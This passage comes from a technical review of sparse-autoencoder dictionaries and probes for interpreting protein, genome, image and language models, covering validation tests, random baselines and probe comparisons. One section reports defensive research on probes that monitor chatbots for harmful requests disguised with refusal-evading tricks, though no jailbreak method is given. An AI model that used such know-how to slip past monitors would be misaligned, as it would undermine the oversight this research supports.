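Some researchers use feature descriptions without testing them. The dictionary for ESMC 6B comes with descriptions of all 16,384 features, which Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* calls "agent-generated". Hu and colleagues say GPT-5 wrote them, and used them to explain their enzyme predictions. The description of the feature most informative about hydrolases mentions the catalytic triad, the three residues that catalyze the reaction in many of these enzymes. That match is encouraging, but the feature's mutual information with the class was 0.025, under 5% of the uncertainty about whether a protein is a hydrolase.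 Because the feature is so weakly informative, its description is poor evidence for how the prediction works.

### Labels for Boltz-1 that could fail

In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) required each label to imply a prediction that annotations could contradict. They used a dictionary of 2,048 features for a middle layer of Boltz-1, the predecessor of Boltz-2, and judged 141 features that fire fairly rarely.

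The first test was whether a feature has a recognisable pattern at all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw five stretches of protein with some residues highlighted. The feature had fired on the highlighted residues in four of them, and Claude had to find the odd one out without a description of the feature. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. A feature passed if Claude was right in at least half of its 24 to 54 trials, and 17 of the 141 features passed.

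In a separate request, the same model wrote a one-sentence description of each feature. Jedryszek and Crook split the description into a claim about the type of residue and a claim about its context, and matched each by hand to a category they could check. They then tested whether the feature favoured the claimed context among residues of the claimed type. According to one label, a feature fires on the histidine of the HRD motif, a three-residue pattern in the catalytic part of kinases. The feature favoured that histidine 4,516-fold over all residues, but much of this comes from its general preference for histidines. Compared with other histidines, the preference was 114-fold.

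| Label | Enrichment of the context (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Catalytic histidine of the HRD motif | 114 (68–178) | Held |
| Lysine or arginine at a binding or active site | 20.3 (12.8–29.6) | Held |
| Histidine or cysteine that binds zinc | 13.0 (9.2–18.1) | Held |
| Glycine in linkers and loops | 1.13 (1.07–1.19) | Held |
| Proline at structural boundaries | 0.94 (0.92–0.95) | Failed |
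| Leucine or isoleucine at the end of a helix | 0.77 (0.51–1.06) | Failed |

The residue claim held for all 17 features, as expected, since the language model had seen the highlighted residues. The context claim held for 11 of the 16 features that had one. Two of the five failures rested on very few residues and may be due to lack of data. The other three features respond, at least weakly, to many occurrences of their preferred residue, and the annotations did not support the context the language model added. The proline feature fires on 86.5% of all prolines, so "proline" would have been a better name.

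The model had also seen SwissProt annotations near the highlighted residues, which could have revealed the answer. Removing the proteins it had seen did not change any result. Removing every protein that supplied any example for a feature left two of the 11 remaining labels with too few residues to test and put one more below the passing threshold. The other eight labels passed this strictest check.

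The intruder trials cost $28.76, or $1.69 for each feature that passed, and Jedryszek and Crook estimate that trials for the whole dictionary would cost about $420. These figures leave out training the dictionary, the description requests and the hours spent matching labels to categories by hand.

Passing the intruder test mostly means that a feature prefers one amino acid. A simple rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted was right in 36.3% of trials, against 34.3% for Claude, and 16 of the 17 features that passed with Claude also passed with the rule. In 150 trials where the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid matched that of the other stretches, Claude was right 15.3% of the time, no better than guessing. The evidence that features reflect biological context comes from the annotation check instead. A future intruder test should use intruders whose highlighted amino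 acids match those of the other stretches.

The team also checked its test on 20 features already known to detect single amino acids, a step worth copying. Claude identified them correctly 17% of the time when its answers were limited to 16 tokens (short pieces of text), and 97% of the time when the limit was 512. Without this check, the team could have concluded that the dictionary was uninterpretable when the test was at fault.

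### How interpretable are features of image models?

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested names with captions because images have no equivalent of SwissProt that labels every patch. They divided each photograph into a four-by-four grid and had one model caption every square. For each feature, a second model read the captions and the feature's weights for five of the images where it was strongest, and named the concept they shared. The second model then read captions from five other strong images and five random ones, and predicted the feature's weight in every square. The correlation between predicted and actual weights is the feature's autointerpretability score.

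Across 27 combinations of three image models, three photograph collections and three types of SAE, the dictionaries explained 89% to 99% of the variance in the activations, but their average autointerpretability scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. One TopK dictionary explained 95% of the variance on bird photographs but scored 0.02. Good reconstruction is therefore no evidence that a person could name the features.

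| Type of SAE | Share of features active | Average autointerpretability score |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | About 50% | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | About 20% | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit, which picks features one after another | 0.8% | 0.28–0.43 |

Only the matching pursuit dictionaries were sparse by the standards of the scientific models above (the ESMC 6B dictionary keeps 0.4% of its features active), so the low TopK scores may not apply to a sparser TopK dictionary. The scores also depend on every model used to produce them. If the captions leave out a fine texture, the second model can't name it, and even a clear feature gets a low score. This would be a serious problem for X-rays, where a general captioning model may omit the faint edge of a collapsed lung.

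Two checks suggest that the score still measures something. When the team shuffled the captions in one setup, the average score fell from 0.35 to about −0.01. They also had people name two features and predict their weights, and people and the model tended to do well on the same images (*r* = 0.62), though this correlation is based on 14 images and its 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. The autointerpretability score did not correlate strongly with any of the other measures, including one designed to test whether a feature responds to a single concept. One such score is therefore weak evidence that a paper's image features are interpretable.

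### Features that match nothing

Fewer than 20% of Simon and Zou's features match a SwissProt concept. An unmatched feature may be something new, something known that the database lacks, an artefact of how people collected the data, or noise. Databases have large gaps. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main collection of short functional motifs in complex organisms held only about 350 entries in 2025.

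The first step is to check that the feature is not noise. The user writes down the feature's apparent pattern from some protein families or patients, then tests whether it predicts where the feature fires in others. If it does not, there is no established pattern to explain yet. The user can also retrain the dictionary from a different random start, but a feature that does not reappear is not necessarily noise. In the Boltz-1 study, the HRD feature and the zinc features poorly matched features from other training runs, although annotations supported their labels.

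Detecting an artefact requires knowing where each input came from. If an unnamed X-ray feature fires on 30% of one hospital's images and almost none elsewhere, it is more likely to reflect a marker or a processing step than a new sign of disease. Comparing patients of similar age and diagnosis across hospitals helps to rule out differences in the patients themselves. Setlur and colleagues checked for a related problem by testing whether each feature fires at a particular place in the sequence, since position alone might explain the feature without any chemistry or structure.

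The next step is to search other databases and the literature. One of Simon and Zou's features marks a single residue in the Nudix box, a motif found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated the feature had the SwissProt label. InterPro, a database that combines several others, lists a Nudix motif for that protein too, so the apparent error was a missing annotation. Such gaps also lower the measured precision of correct names, so a feature's false positives are worth checking before rejecting its name. Other kinds of description may also help. At layer 4, Setlur and colleagues found that 61% of features were significantly linked to InterPro's residue labels, and 94% to at least one of the labels, motifs, positions or shapes they tested.

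The remaining features are at best candidate findings. Murakami and colleagues report features that mark residues not previously known to stabilise nanobodies. A laboratory can use the dictionary to choose which residues to test first, then mutate them and measure whether the nanobody melts at a lower temperature.

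## Checking a dictionary against random, repeated and simpler alternatives

Even when a feature's name predicts where it fires, the feature may reveal little about the model. A dictionary of random directions might contain a feature whose name predicts its firing just as well. Training the dictionary again might not produce the same feature, a single neuron might work equally well, and the model might not use the feature at all. Researchers can check for each of these problems, though most of the evidence so far comes from language models and general image models.

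### Random dictionaries and untrained models

In a null test, the researcher trains a second SAE on the same activations, with the same size and sparsity, but keeps part of it fixed at random values. The researcher then scores both SAEs the same way. If their scores are similar, a high score does not show that the ordinary SAE found anything meaningful.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran this test on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, with dictionaries of 73,728 features. They restricted the SAE in three ways:

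- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions, and only the encoder learns.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random rows, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the directions.
- A soft-frozen decoder can move its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which means staying within 37 degrees of it.

The table gives the results for a BatchTopK SAE with about 160 active features per token. The classification score is the accuracy of the single feature that best separates two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews. Guessing scores 0.5. The editing score is high if changing the features alters one fact about a city, such as its country, and leaves others, such as its language, unchanged.

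| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Classification | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the interpretability test, a language model described each feature and then used the description to sort 100 texts by whether they activate the feature. The fully trained features scored 0.90 on average and the soft-frozen ones 0.88.

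Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their random baselines match trained SAEs. However, their headline comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline does well on all of them. The two fully frozen baselines reconstruct the activations far worse than the trained SAE. The soft-frozen baseline can still learn a good deal, because a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that point. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

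For feature names, the frozen encoder is the better control, because the encoder determines when a feature fires. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Training therefore seems to matter, but less than a score of 0.90 would suggest without a baseline. Across two models and three layers, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for classification and 20 of 30 for editing. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against the method. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat randomised SAEs as one of the controls that a claim about meaning needs.

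Korznikov and colleagues' other experiment is more worrying for medicine. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with some directions much rarer than others, and gave each SAE the correct size and sparsity. All four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. If real activations behave the same way, a dictionary could fit a hospital's X-rays well but have no feature for a rare disease. TopK's advantage may not carry over to real activations, since its frozen versions were again competitive on Gemma.

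Another null test trains the SAE as usual, but on the activations of a network with the same architecture and random weights. This tests whether training the model mattered, while a frozen SAE tests whether training the dictionary did. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on randomised language models and, according to Lamsiyah and colleagues, got average interpretability scores similar to those for trained models in several settings. An untrained network still passes on information about its input, and an SAE can find patterns in that information.

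Protein researchers need both tests. An untrained protein model receives the identity of every residue, so a dictionary for it could easily contain a clean "proline" feature, which would not be evidence of anything a trained model has learned. Shuffling the labels, as Setlur and colleagues did, shows that a match between a feature and a label is not luck, but features from an untrained model could pass that test too. A useful report would give the number of matched SwissProt concepts for the ordinary dictionary, for one with a frozen encoder and for one trained on an untrained model. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP, a general model of images and text, only by looking at example images. Some trained features were clearer at two of the four layers, but many at the other two remained ambiguous.

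### Training again with another seed or size

The random seed sets the SAE's starting values. To test repetition, the researcher trains the same SAE with a new seed and looks for the most similar direction in the new dictionary for each feature in the old one. With 16,384 random directions in 2,560 dimensions, the size of the ESMC 6B dictionary, the best match would have a cosine of only about 0.08, so a cosine of 0.7 or more is very unlikely to be luck. (The chance level is higher if a few directions dominate the activations.)

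Paulo and Belrose ran this test in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). In a dictionary of 131,000 features for the language model Llama 3 8B, only about 30% recurred when they retrained with another random seed. TopK SAEs are convenient, but they were less stable than SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at equal sparsity.

After 5% of training, most directions in one of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs had barely moved from their random starting points, yet the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end of training. If much of the fit comes from learning how to combine such directions, this may partly explain why two seeds can produce different dictionaries that fit equally well.

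In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues varied the dictionary's size instead, moving features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some could replace features the smaller dictionary already had, but others improved its reconstruction, so it had been missing something. Many of the larger dictionary's features also break down further, so a larger dictionary doesn't simply add the missing features. When the researchers trained a second SAE on the first one's feature directions, a feature for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

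These results make it hard to justify calling a feature "the model's own concept" just because one SAE found it. The feature is one workable way to describe the activations, and a different seed or dictionary size gives a different one. Recurrence is evidence that a feature is more than an accident of one run, but as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, it does not validate the feature's meaning. Several runs may find the same artefact. Failure to recur isn't conclusive either, as the Boltz-1 feature for the catalytic histidine of kinases showed.

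To check a claim about one feature, it seems best to repeat the whole search. A team could train five dictionaries with different seeds, look in each for a feature that marks chest drains, test it on held-out images and report how many of the five have a feature that passes. Comparing the images that activate the features is safer than comparing only their directions, because feature splitting can divide one concept differently in each run. A hospital that finds no drain feature in its first dictionary should also try other seeds before drawing a conclusion.

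A feature should also stay active when small changes to a text preserve the text's meaning. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used TopK SAEs on GPT-2 to measure how often features that were active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. For rare features, active on 0.5% to 5% of activations, the rate fell from 0.645 with *k* = 32 to 0.497 with *k* = 128, although the larger *k* gave a better reconstruction. Dictionary size made little difference.

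Many rare features score just above the cut-off for the top *k*, so a slight change to the input can let another feature displace them. The features nearest the cut-off dropped out 94.1% of the time, and those farthest from it 0.6%. Some of these losses are correct, because a feature for a word should stop firing when that word is removed. Doctors could run the same test on two X-rays of one patient taken minutes apart, and biologists could run it on closely related proteins with the same function.

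### Neurons and principal components

A dictionary should also beat units that take little or no computation to find. Principal components are the directions, all at right angles to each other, along which the activations vary most, and a standard calculation finds them. In Evo 1, four principal components hold 99% of the variance, so an SAE that explained 95% would do worse than those four. A paper that reports a good fit should also report how many principal components achieve the same fit. Because principal components must be at right angles, they cannot follow concepts whose directions overlap, which makes them a better baseline for the fit than for the names given to units.

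Neurons are the more serious alternative to SAE features. Most earlier comparisons favoured SAEs, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these comparisons used the wrong neurons. Each layer of a language model contains a block called an MLP, which expands its input into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each one separately and compresses the list again. Earlier work compared SAE features with the numbers after compression, while Arora and colleagues used the longer list inside the block. Training may give individual numbers in that list a role, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately before compression mixes them.

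Arora and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement. Given "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do". They estimated how much each unit contributed to this preference, kept the units with the highest estimates and set all the others to their average values. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits built from the numbers inside the MLP blocks were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the compressed numbers. Circuits built from SAE features were somewhat smaller still. A better method of estimating the contributions closed that gap, and about 200 neurons then preserved nearly all of the preference. This shows that a model can do one narrow task with few neurons, but not that a person could say what each of those neurons represents.

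In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went much further, arguing that he and others had misread the main evidence for superposition. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, and had helped to popularise superposition. A famous neuron in the image model InceptionV1 fires on both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which looked like two unrelated concepts packed together. He now thinks it detects a V shape that both share. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were readable, but he reports that 99% to 100% became easy to interpret when he trained the network with modern changes to its architecture, keeping the same size and data. He also describes neurons in language models that grow by association, such as one that detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself".

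Cammarata's best-known figure comes from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. The audit counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and estimates that about 90% of these sides have one main job. He warns that the figure depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single thing. His 2023 project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model, GPT-2 XL. The Hindustan Times reports that he now puts the share in that model at about 70%, based on a sample of 500 neurons. Better tools and looser criteria could both have contributed to the increase.

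According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

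Cammarata and colleagues followed with measurements on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that the model's loss rose by only 2.9% when they zeroed, for each token, the weakest 92.2% of the neurons they studied. Written descriptions of the neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, compared with random text. This is an easy comparison, though, and the soft-frozen SAE features scored 0.88 on a similar one. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

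In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) then measured how many neurons 23 models need for each token if the loss is allowed to rise by 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. So an explanation in terms of neurons could get longer as models grow, even if every neuron is readable. The group has not yet tested the 90% claim itself.

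The dispute doesn't settle whether superposition occurs. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, an observation about neurons, from superposition, one hypothesis about its cause. Even if Cammarata is right that most neurons inside the MLP blocks have one main function, concepts may still overlap in the shorter list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. Researchers usually train SAEs on that list.

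Many protein and medical image models contain the same kind of MLP block, so the comparison is easy to repeat on them, but the result may differ. Most scientific models are far smaller than Qwen3-32B, and Cammarata found that neurons in smaller versions of his image network covered coarser concepts. Naming a neuron in a protein model also takes knowledge that a general language model may lack. Single channels worked well in PILLAR-0, the CT scan model, which is encouraging, but that experiment did not include an SAE. As with database matches, anyone making the comparison should score the best units on held-out data, because a dictionary has more units than a layer has neurons and so more chances of a lucky match.

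### Ablating and amplifying features

The checks so far concern how well a feature describes the activations. To find out whether it affects the output, the researcher changes its weight from *f* to a new value *f′* and lets the remaining layers run on the edited activation:

*a′ = a + (f′ − f)d*

If the drain feature has a weight of 5 on an X-ray, ablating it subtracts 5*d* from the activation, and doubling its weight adds 5*d*. Some researchers instead replace the whole activation with the edited reconstruction. This also removes whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the output may change even if the feature has no effect. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the reconstruction error in the activation, as the formula above does.

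The effect of ablating a feature should be compared with the effect of other changes of the same size. Suppose that ablating the drain feature lowers the predicted probability of pneumothorax from 0.90 to 0.60. The researcher then subtracts the directions of other features active on the same X-ray, one at a time, each also multiplied by 5. If the probability usually falls to about 0.60, the classifier is sensitive to any change of that size, not to the drain feature in particular. Random directions are a weaker control, because later layers probably respond little to most of them. The researcher should also check the classifier's other outputs. If ablating the drain feature lowers the probability of every disease, the feature may be important to the classifier, but the result is not evidence of a shortcut specific to pneumothorax.

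In Korznikov and colleagues' editing test, an SAE with random directions scored 0.55 and a fully trained one scored 0.72, so more than half of the trained SAE's score did not depend on learned directions. At a later layer of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test could hardly distinguish a trained SAE from a frozen one. Because the test also involves learning which combination of features to change, a high score is weak evidence about any single feature.

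An effect larger than its control can still be misleading. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues. To illustrate it, suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 if the X-ray shows a drain and 0 otherwise, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every real image, but the output would change if it were anything else. A feature with direction (0.71, 0.71) has a weight of 0.71 on an image with a drain, whose activation is (1, 0). Ablating the feature changes the activation to about (0.5, −0.5). The output changes because the second number is no longer 0, even though the classifier never used the drain.

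SAE training discourages such a direction, because using it would make the reconstruction of the second number worse. The danger is greater when researchers pick a direction for its effect on the output. It helps to make sure the edited activation resembles real ones, for example by setting the feature to a weight it has on another image instead of an extreme value. An edit can also understate a feature's role, when another pathway or a split feature makes up for the removed feature.

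Researchers who steer a model by amplifying a feature should also try a simpler direction, the average activation on inputs with the desired property minus the average on inputs without it. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark that tests whether a language model answers in a chosen language. The simple direction scored 84.5 and its SAE counterpart scored 42.3, though the two methods edited different layers, which may explain part of the gap. The simple direction requires labelled examples, so a dictionary is still useful when there are none.

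### A checklist for reading a paper

- **Description:** The name predicts where the feature fires on new inputs, including inputs that closely resemble the positive ones but lack the property.
- **Random dictionary:** An SAE with a frozen encoder, of the same size and sparsity, scores clearly lower in the same test.
- **Untrained model:** If the paper says that the model learned something, the result is much weaker in a copy of the model with random weights.
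- **Repetition:** The paper reports how many seeds and dictionary sizes produced the feature, and whether it survives harmless changes to the input.
- **Simpler units:** The paper compares its fit with principal components, and its matches to known concepts with single neurons, including those inside the MLP blocks.
- **Causal effect:** The edit keeps the reconstruction error, has a larger effect than edits of equal size to other active features, and leaves unrelated outputs mostly unchanged.

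## Sparse dictionaries compared with probes

A hospital that suspects its classifier relies on chest drains can look for them without a dictionary, by labeling some X-rays and training a probe. When the user can name the concept in advance, probes have usually matched or beaten dictionaries with much less computation. The case for dictionaries is stronger when nobody knows what to look for, but researchers have tested this use less thoroughly.

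### How a probe learns, and what its score means

A logistic regression probe converts its weighted sum, *w·a + b*, into a probability as follows:

*p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))*

The loss is −log *p* for an X-ray with a drain and −log(1 − *p*) for one without. For an X-ray with a drain, a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to lower the average loss. With 1,000 numbers per activation and 200 labelled X-rays, some *w* will almost always separate the training images perfectly, even if the labels are random. Developers therefore add a penalty on large weights, choose its strength on a validation set, and report the score on a third set of images.

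A high score on that third set shows that a weighted sum of the activations can predict the concept. As with the demographic probes, it doesn't show that the model uses the concept. The score may also partly reflect what the probe itself learned. A large probe can learn a lookup table, so its score may be weak evidence of how the model organises information.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure this. The researcher invents a task whose labels are random but consistent, so that a probe can solve it only by memorising. Suppose a probe predicts whether a residue lies in a helix, with equal numbers of helix and non-helix residues. For the control task, the researcher gives each of the 8,000 possible three-residue strings a random label, and every residue takes the label of the string centred on it. The results might look like this:

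| Hypothetical probe | Helix accuracy | Control accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88% | 60% | 28 points |
| Neural network with a hidden layer | 91% | 85% | 6 points |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. The larger probe is more accurate, but it could have reached 91% largely by memorising which strings tend to form helices. The linear probe's 88% is better evidence that the model itself represents helices. The test works only if the same strings occur in the training and test data. X-rays do not repeat, but a hospital with several images per patient could give each patient a random label and check whether the probe has learned to recognise patients.

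Even a selective probe doesn't show whether the model uses the concept. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds a sensitivity test to the probe. The user trains a linear probe to separate images that show the concept from random images, takes the direction of *w* as the concept's direction, and calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the model's output. Suppose that for one X-ray the gradient of the pneumothorax score is (2, −1) and the drain direction is (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "drain" raises the score. If the dot product is positive for 90 of 100 pneumothorax X-rays, the TCAV score is 0.9. The user repeats this with other sets of random images and compares the scores with those of "concepts" made from random images.

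The TCAV score counts only the signs of the effects, so a score of 0.9 is possible whether the effects are large or negligible. The direction may also reflect features that accompany drains in the labelled images, such as the posture of very ill patients. The score still comes closer than the probe's accuracy to showing whether the model uses information about drains.

### A test on 113 tasks

Dictionaries might help with probing because, if each feature stands for one concept, a probe that reads a few features should be less likely to fit noise than one that reads thousands of neurons. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on the language model Gemma-2-9B with 113 yes-or-no tasks, and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks included detecting ungrammatical sentences, recognising basketball players by name and sorting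 medical texts by type of cancer.

For the ordinary probes, they recorded the activation at the last token of each text and fitted five kinds of classifier to it: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For the SAE probes, they passed the same activation through a published SAE, ranked its features by how much their average weight differed between positive and negative training texts, and fitted a logistic regression to the top 16 or 128 features.

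With so many methods, the best test score could easily be due to luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the method with the best validation score, as a user would, and only then looked at its test score. They did this once with the ordinary probes alone and once with the SAE probes added. If SAEs help, the second test score should be higher. Validation data could not guide the choice when the labels were corrupted or the test data came from a different distribution, so in those two conditions they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

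| Condition | What they varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 balanced training texts | Picked for 14 of 113 tasks; average score slightly lower |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training texts | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Imbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive texts | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Noisy labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | No meaningful gain at any level |
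| Shifted data | Translated or altered texts, on 8 tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

The conditions with scarce or imbalanced data are the most relevant to medicine, where a hospital may have a dozen labelled cases of a rare disease. The SAE probes often scored best on the validation data, for up to 40 tasks in a condition, but choosing them did not raise the test scores.

In one of the shifted tasks, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English texts but only 0.64 in French texts. The feature did not fire on the French phrase at all. It was narrower than the concept the user had in mind, and English test data could not have revealed this. Likewise, a feature that detects drains at one hospital could turn out to detect only one brand of drain.

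### Why better pooling removed an advantage

Bricken and colleagues had earlier reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones when they used each feature's maximum weight over all tokens in a text, a method called max pooling. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks. The SAE probes beat the ordinary probes 2.2% of the time when they used only the last token, and 19.6% of the time with max pooling.

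But this compares an SAE probe that reads the whole text with an ordinary probe that reads one token. Taking each neuron's maximum across tokens does not make the comparison fair, because it combines values from different tokens. If two tokens have the activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), the maximum is (3, 3), which neither token had. A feature's weight can keep its meaning when taken from a single token, but a neuron's value often means little without the values of the other neurons on the same token.

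Kantamneni and colleagues therefore gave the ordinary probe a learned form of pooling, called attention pooling. The probe has two lists of weights, *q* and *v*. For each token's activation *aₜ*, *q·aₜ* determines how much the token counts and *v·aₜ* measures the evidence for the concept:

*score = Σₜ αₜ (v·aₜ)*, with *αₜ = e^(q·aₜ) / Σₛ e^(q·aₛ)*

The shares *αₜ* add up to 1, so the probe can put nearly all the weight on the few tokens that matter. When users could choose between pooled and last-token versions of both methods, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

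OpenAI researchers Tillman and Mossing (2025) reported a result more favourable to SAEs in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They trained probes on GPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, false answers and the sentiment of film reviews. SAE probes with maximum pooling generally beat last-token probes, except on sentiment when training data were scarce. The SAE probes generalised worse in two of four tests on a different kind of text. The study had no attention-pooled baseline, so it is unclear whether the SAE or the pooling made the difference. The most data-efficient method used no SAE. It added a question to the text, such as whether the passage contained violence, and probed the last token, where the model had presumably gathered the relevant information. Most protein, genome and image models cannot take such a question, so attention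 pooling is the obvious alternative for them.

Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude in their survey that how the baseline is built matters, but that researchers can't attribute every disagreement between papers to it without matching the models, data, feature selection and classifiers. They recommend comparing SAE probes with supervised probes that receive the same information. They also warn that a useful predictor may not correspond to anything the model uses, which applies equally to SAE features and probes.

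### Google DeepMind's results

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a related test in 2025, on detecting users who ask a chatbot for help with something harmful. They trained their probes on 4,046 prompts, some of them disguised with tricks that get around a chatbot's refusals. The final test used different collections of prompts and different tricks.

An ordinary linear probe had a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.999, even on the shifted prompts. No single SAE feature fit the training data as well. About 20 features together matched the probe on familiar prompts but did distinctly worse on the shifted ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAE further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

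Part of the problem was that the SAE had discarded useful information. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on shifted ones. A reconstruction that looks nearly lossless on data like the training set can therefore lose information that a user needs for different data, such as data from a second hospital.

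After these and other negative results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority. Marks, discussing the post, objected that even a perfect SAE might not beat an ordinary probe on shifted data. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs find those concepts. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, replied that a slightly lower score would not have troubled him, but that such a clear gap suggests the SAE had failed to find the right concepts. Either way, the result is a reason to prefer the probe for this task, but it is weaker evidence about whether the SAE's other features are real. The two negative studies are also not fully independent, since Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both.

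### Resistance genes in Evo 2

The closest scientific comparison uses the genome model Evo 2. Guntoro and colleagues trained probes on its layer 26 activations to find genes that make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Each example was a gene with some surrounding DNA.

Each of the 2,229 resistance genes was paired with a negative example, a gene from the same genome that was not a resistance gene. For 99.6% of the resistance genes, the partner's length was within 20% and its share of the bases G and C was within 5 percentage points. Resistance genes may be more common in some species, or may differ from other genes in length or in their share of G and C, so without this matching a probe could score well by detecting those differences. No genome contributed to both the training and test sets, but copies of the same gene could still appear in both because resistance genes often spread between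 bacteria. The scores may therefore be lower on unfamiliar gene families.

The linear probe, which averages its score over all bases, reached an AUROC of 0.888 on the test genomes. A probe with attention pooling reached 0.977. Attention may not explain the whole improvement, because the linear probe learned from labels for individual bases and the attention probe from one label per region. Separate linear probes for five classes of antibiotic each distinguished their class from the other four with an AUROC of at least 0.989.

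For the dictionary, Guntoro and colleagues used the published Evo 2 SAE and looked for features whose average weight differed between groups of genes. Two features were more active on genes for resistance to macrolides, a class of antibiotics, than on other resistance genes. They reported no AUROC for any feature, and they used the same data to choose the features and to display them. With 32,768 features to choose from, some will show a large difference by chance, so the two features are candidates that still need to be tested on other genomes.

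Guntoro and colleagues found the probes more consistent, but they acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The probes were trained on labelled resistance genes, while the SAE had been trained on other DNA without labels. On short stretches of DNA, the SAE's reconstruction error was about 25% of the error from replacing the activations with zeros. The pooling methods again differed, this time to the SAE's disadvantage, because averaging diluted its features while the attention probe could ignore the DNA around the gene.

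The work is a hackathon preprint, so it is best read as a demonstration that probes on Evo 2 work well. A fair comparison would choose the SAE features on the training genomes, pool them with attention as the probes do, and report their AUROC on the same test genomes. The macrolide features would then be compared with the macrolide probe's AUROC of 0.994.

### Are dictionaries better for unknown concepts?

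In all these tests, the researchers chose a concept and gave it to both methods. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that dictionaries are the wrong tool for this. They say probes are for acting on known concepts and dictionaries are for discovering unknown ones, much as Beattie and colleagues distinguish confirmation from discovery. For example, a user who wants to know which properties of a headline attract clicks can search a dictionary's thousands of features for those that predict clicks.

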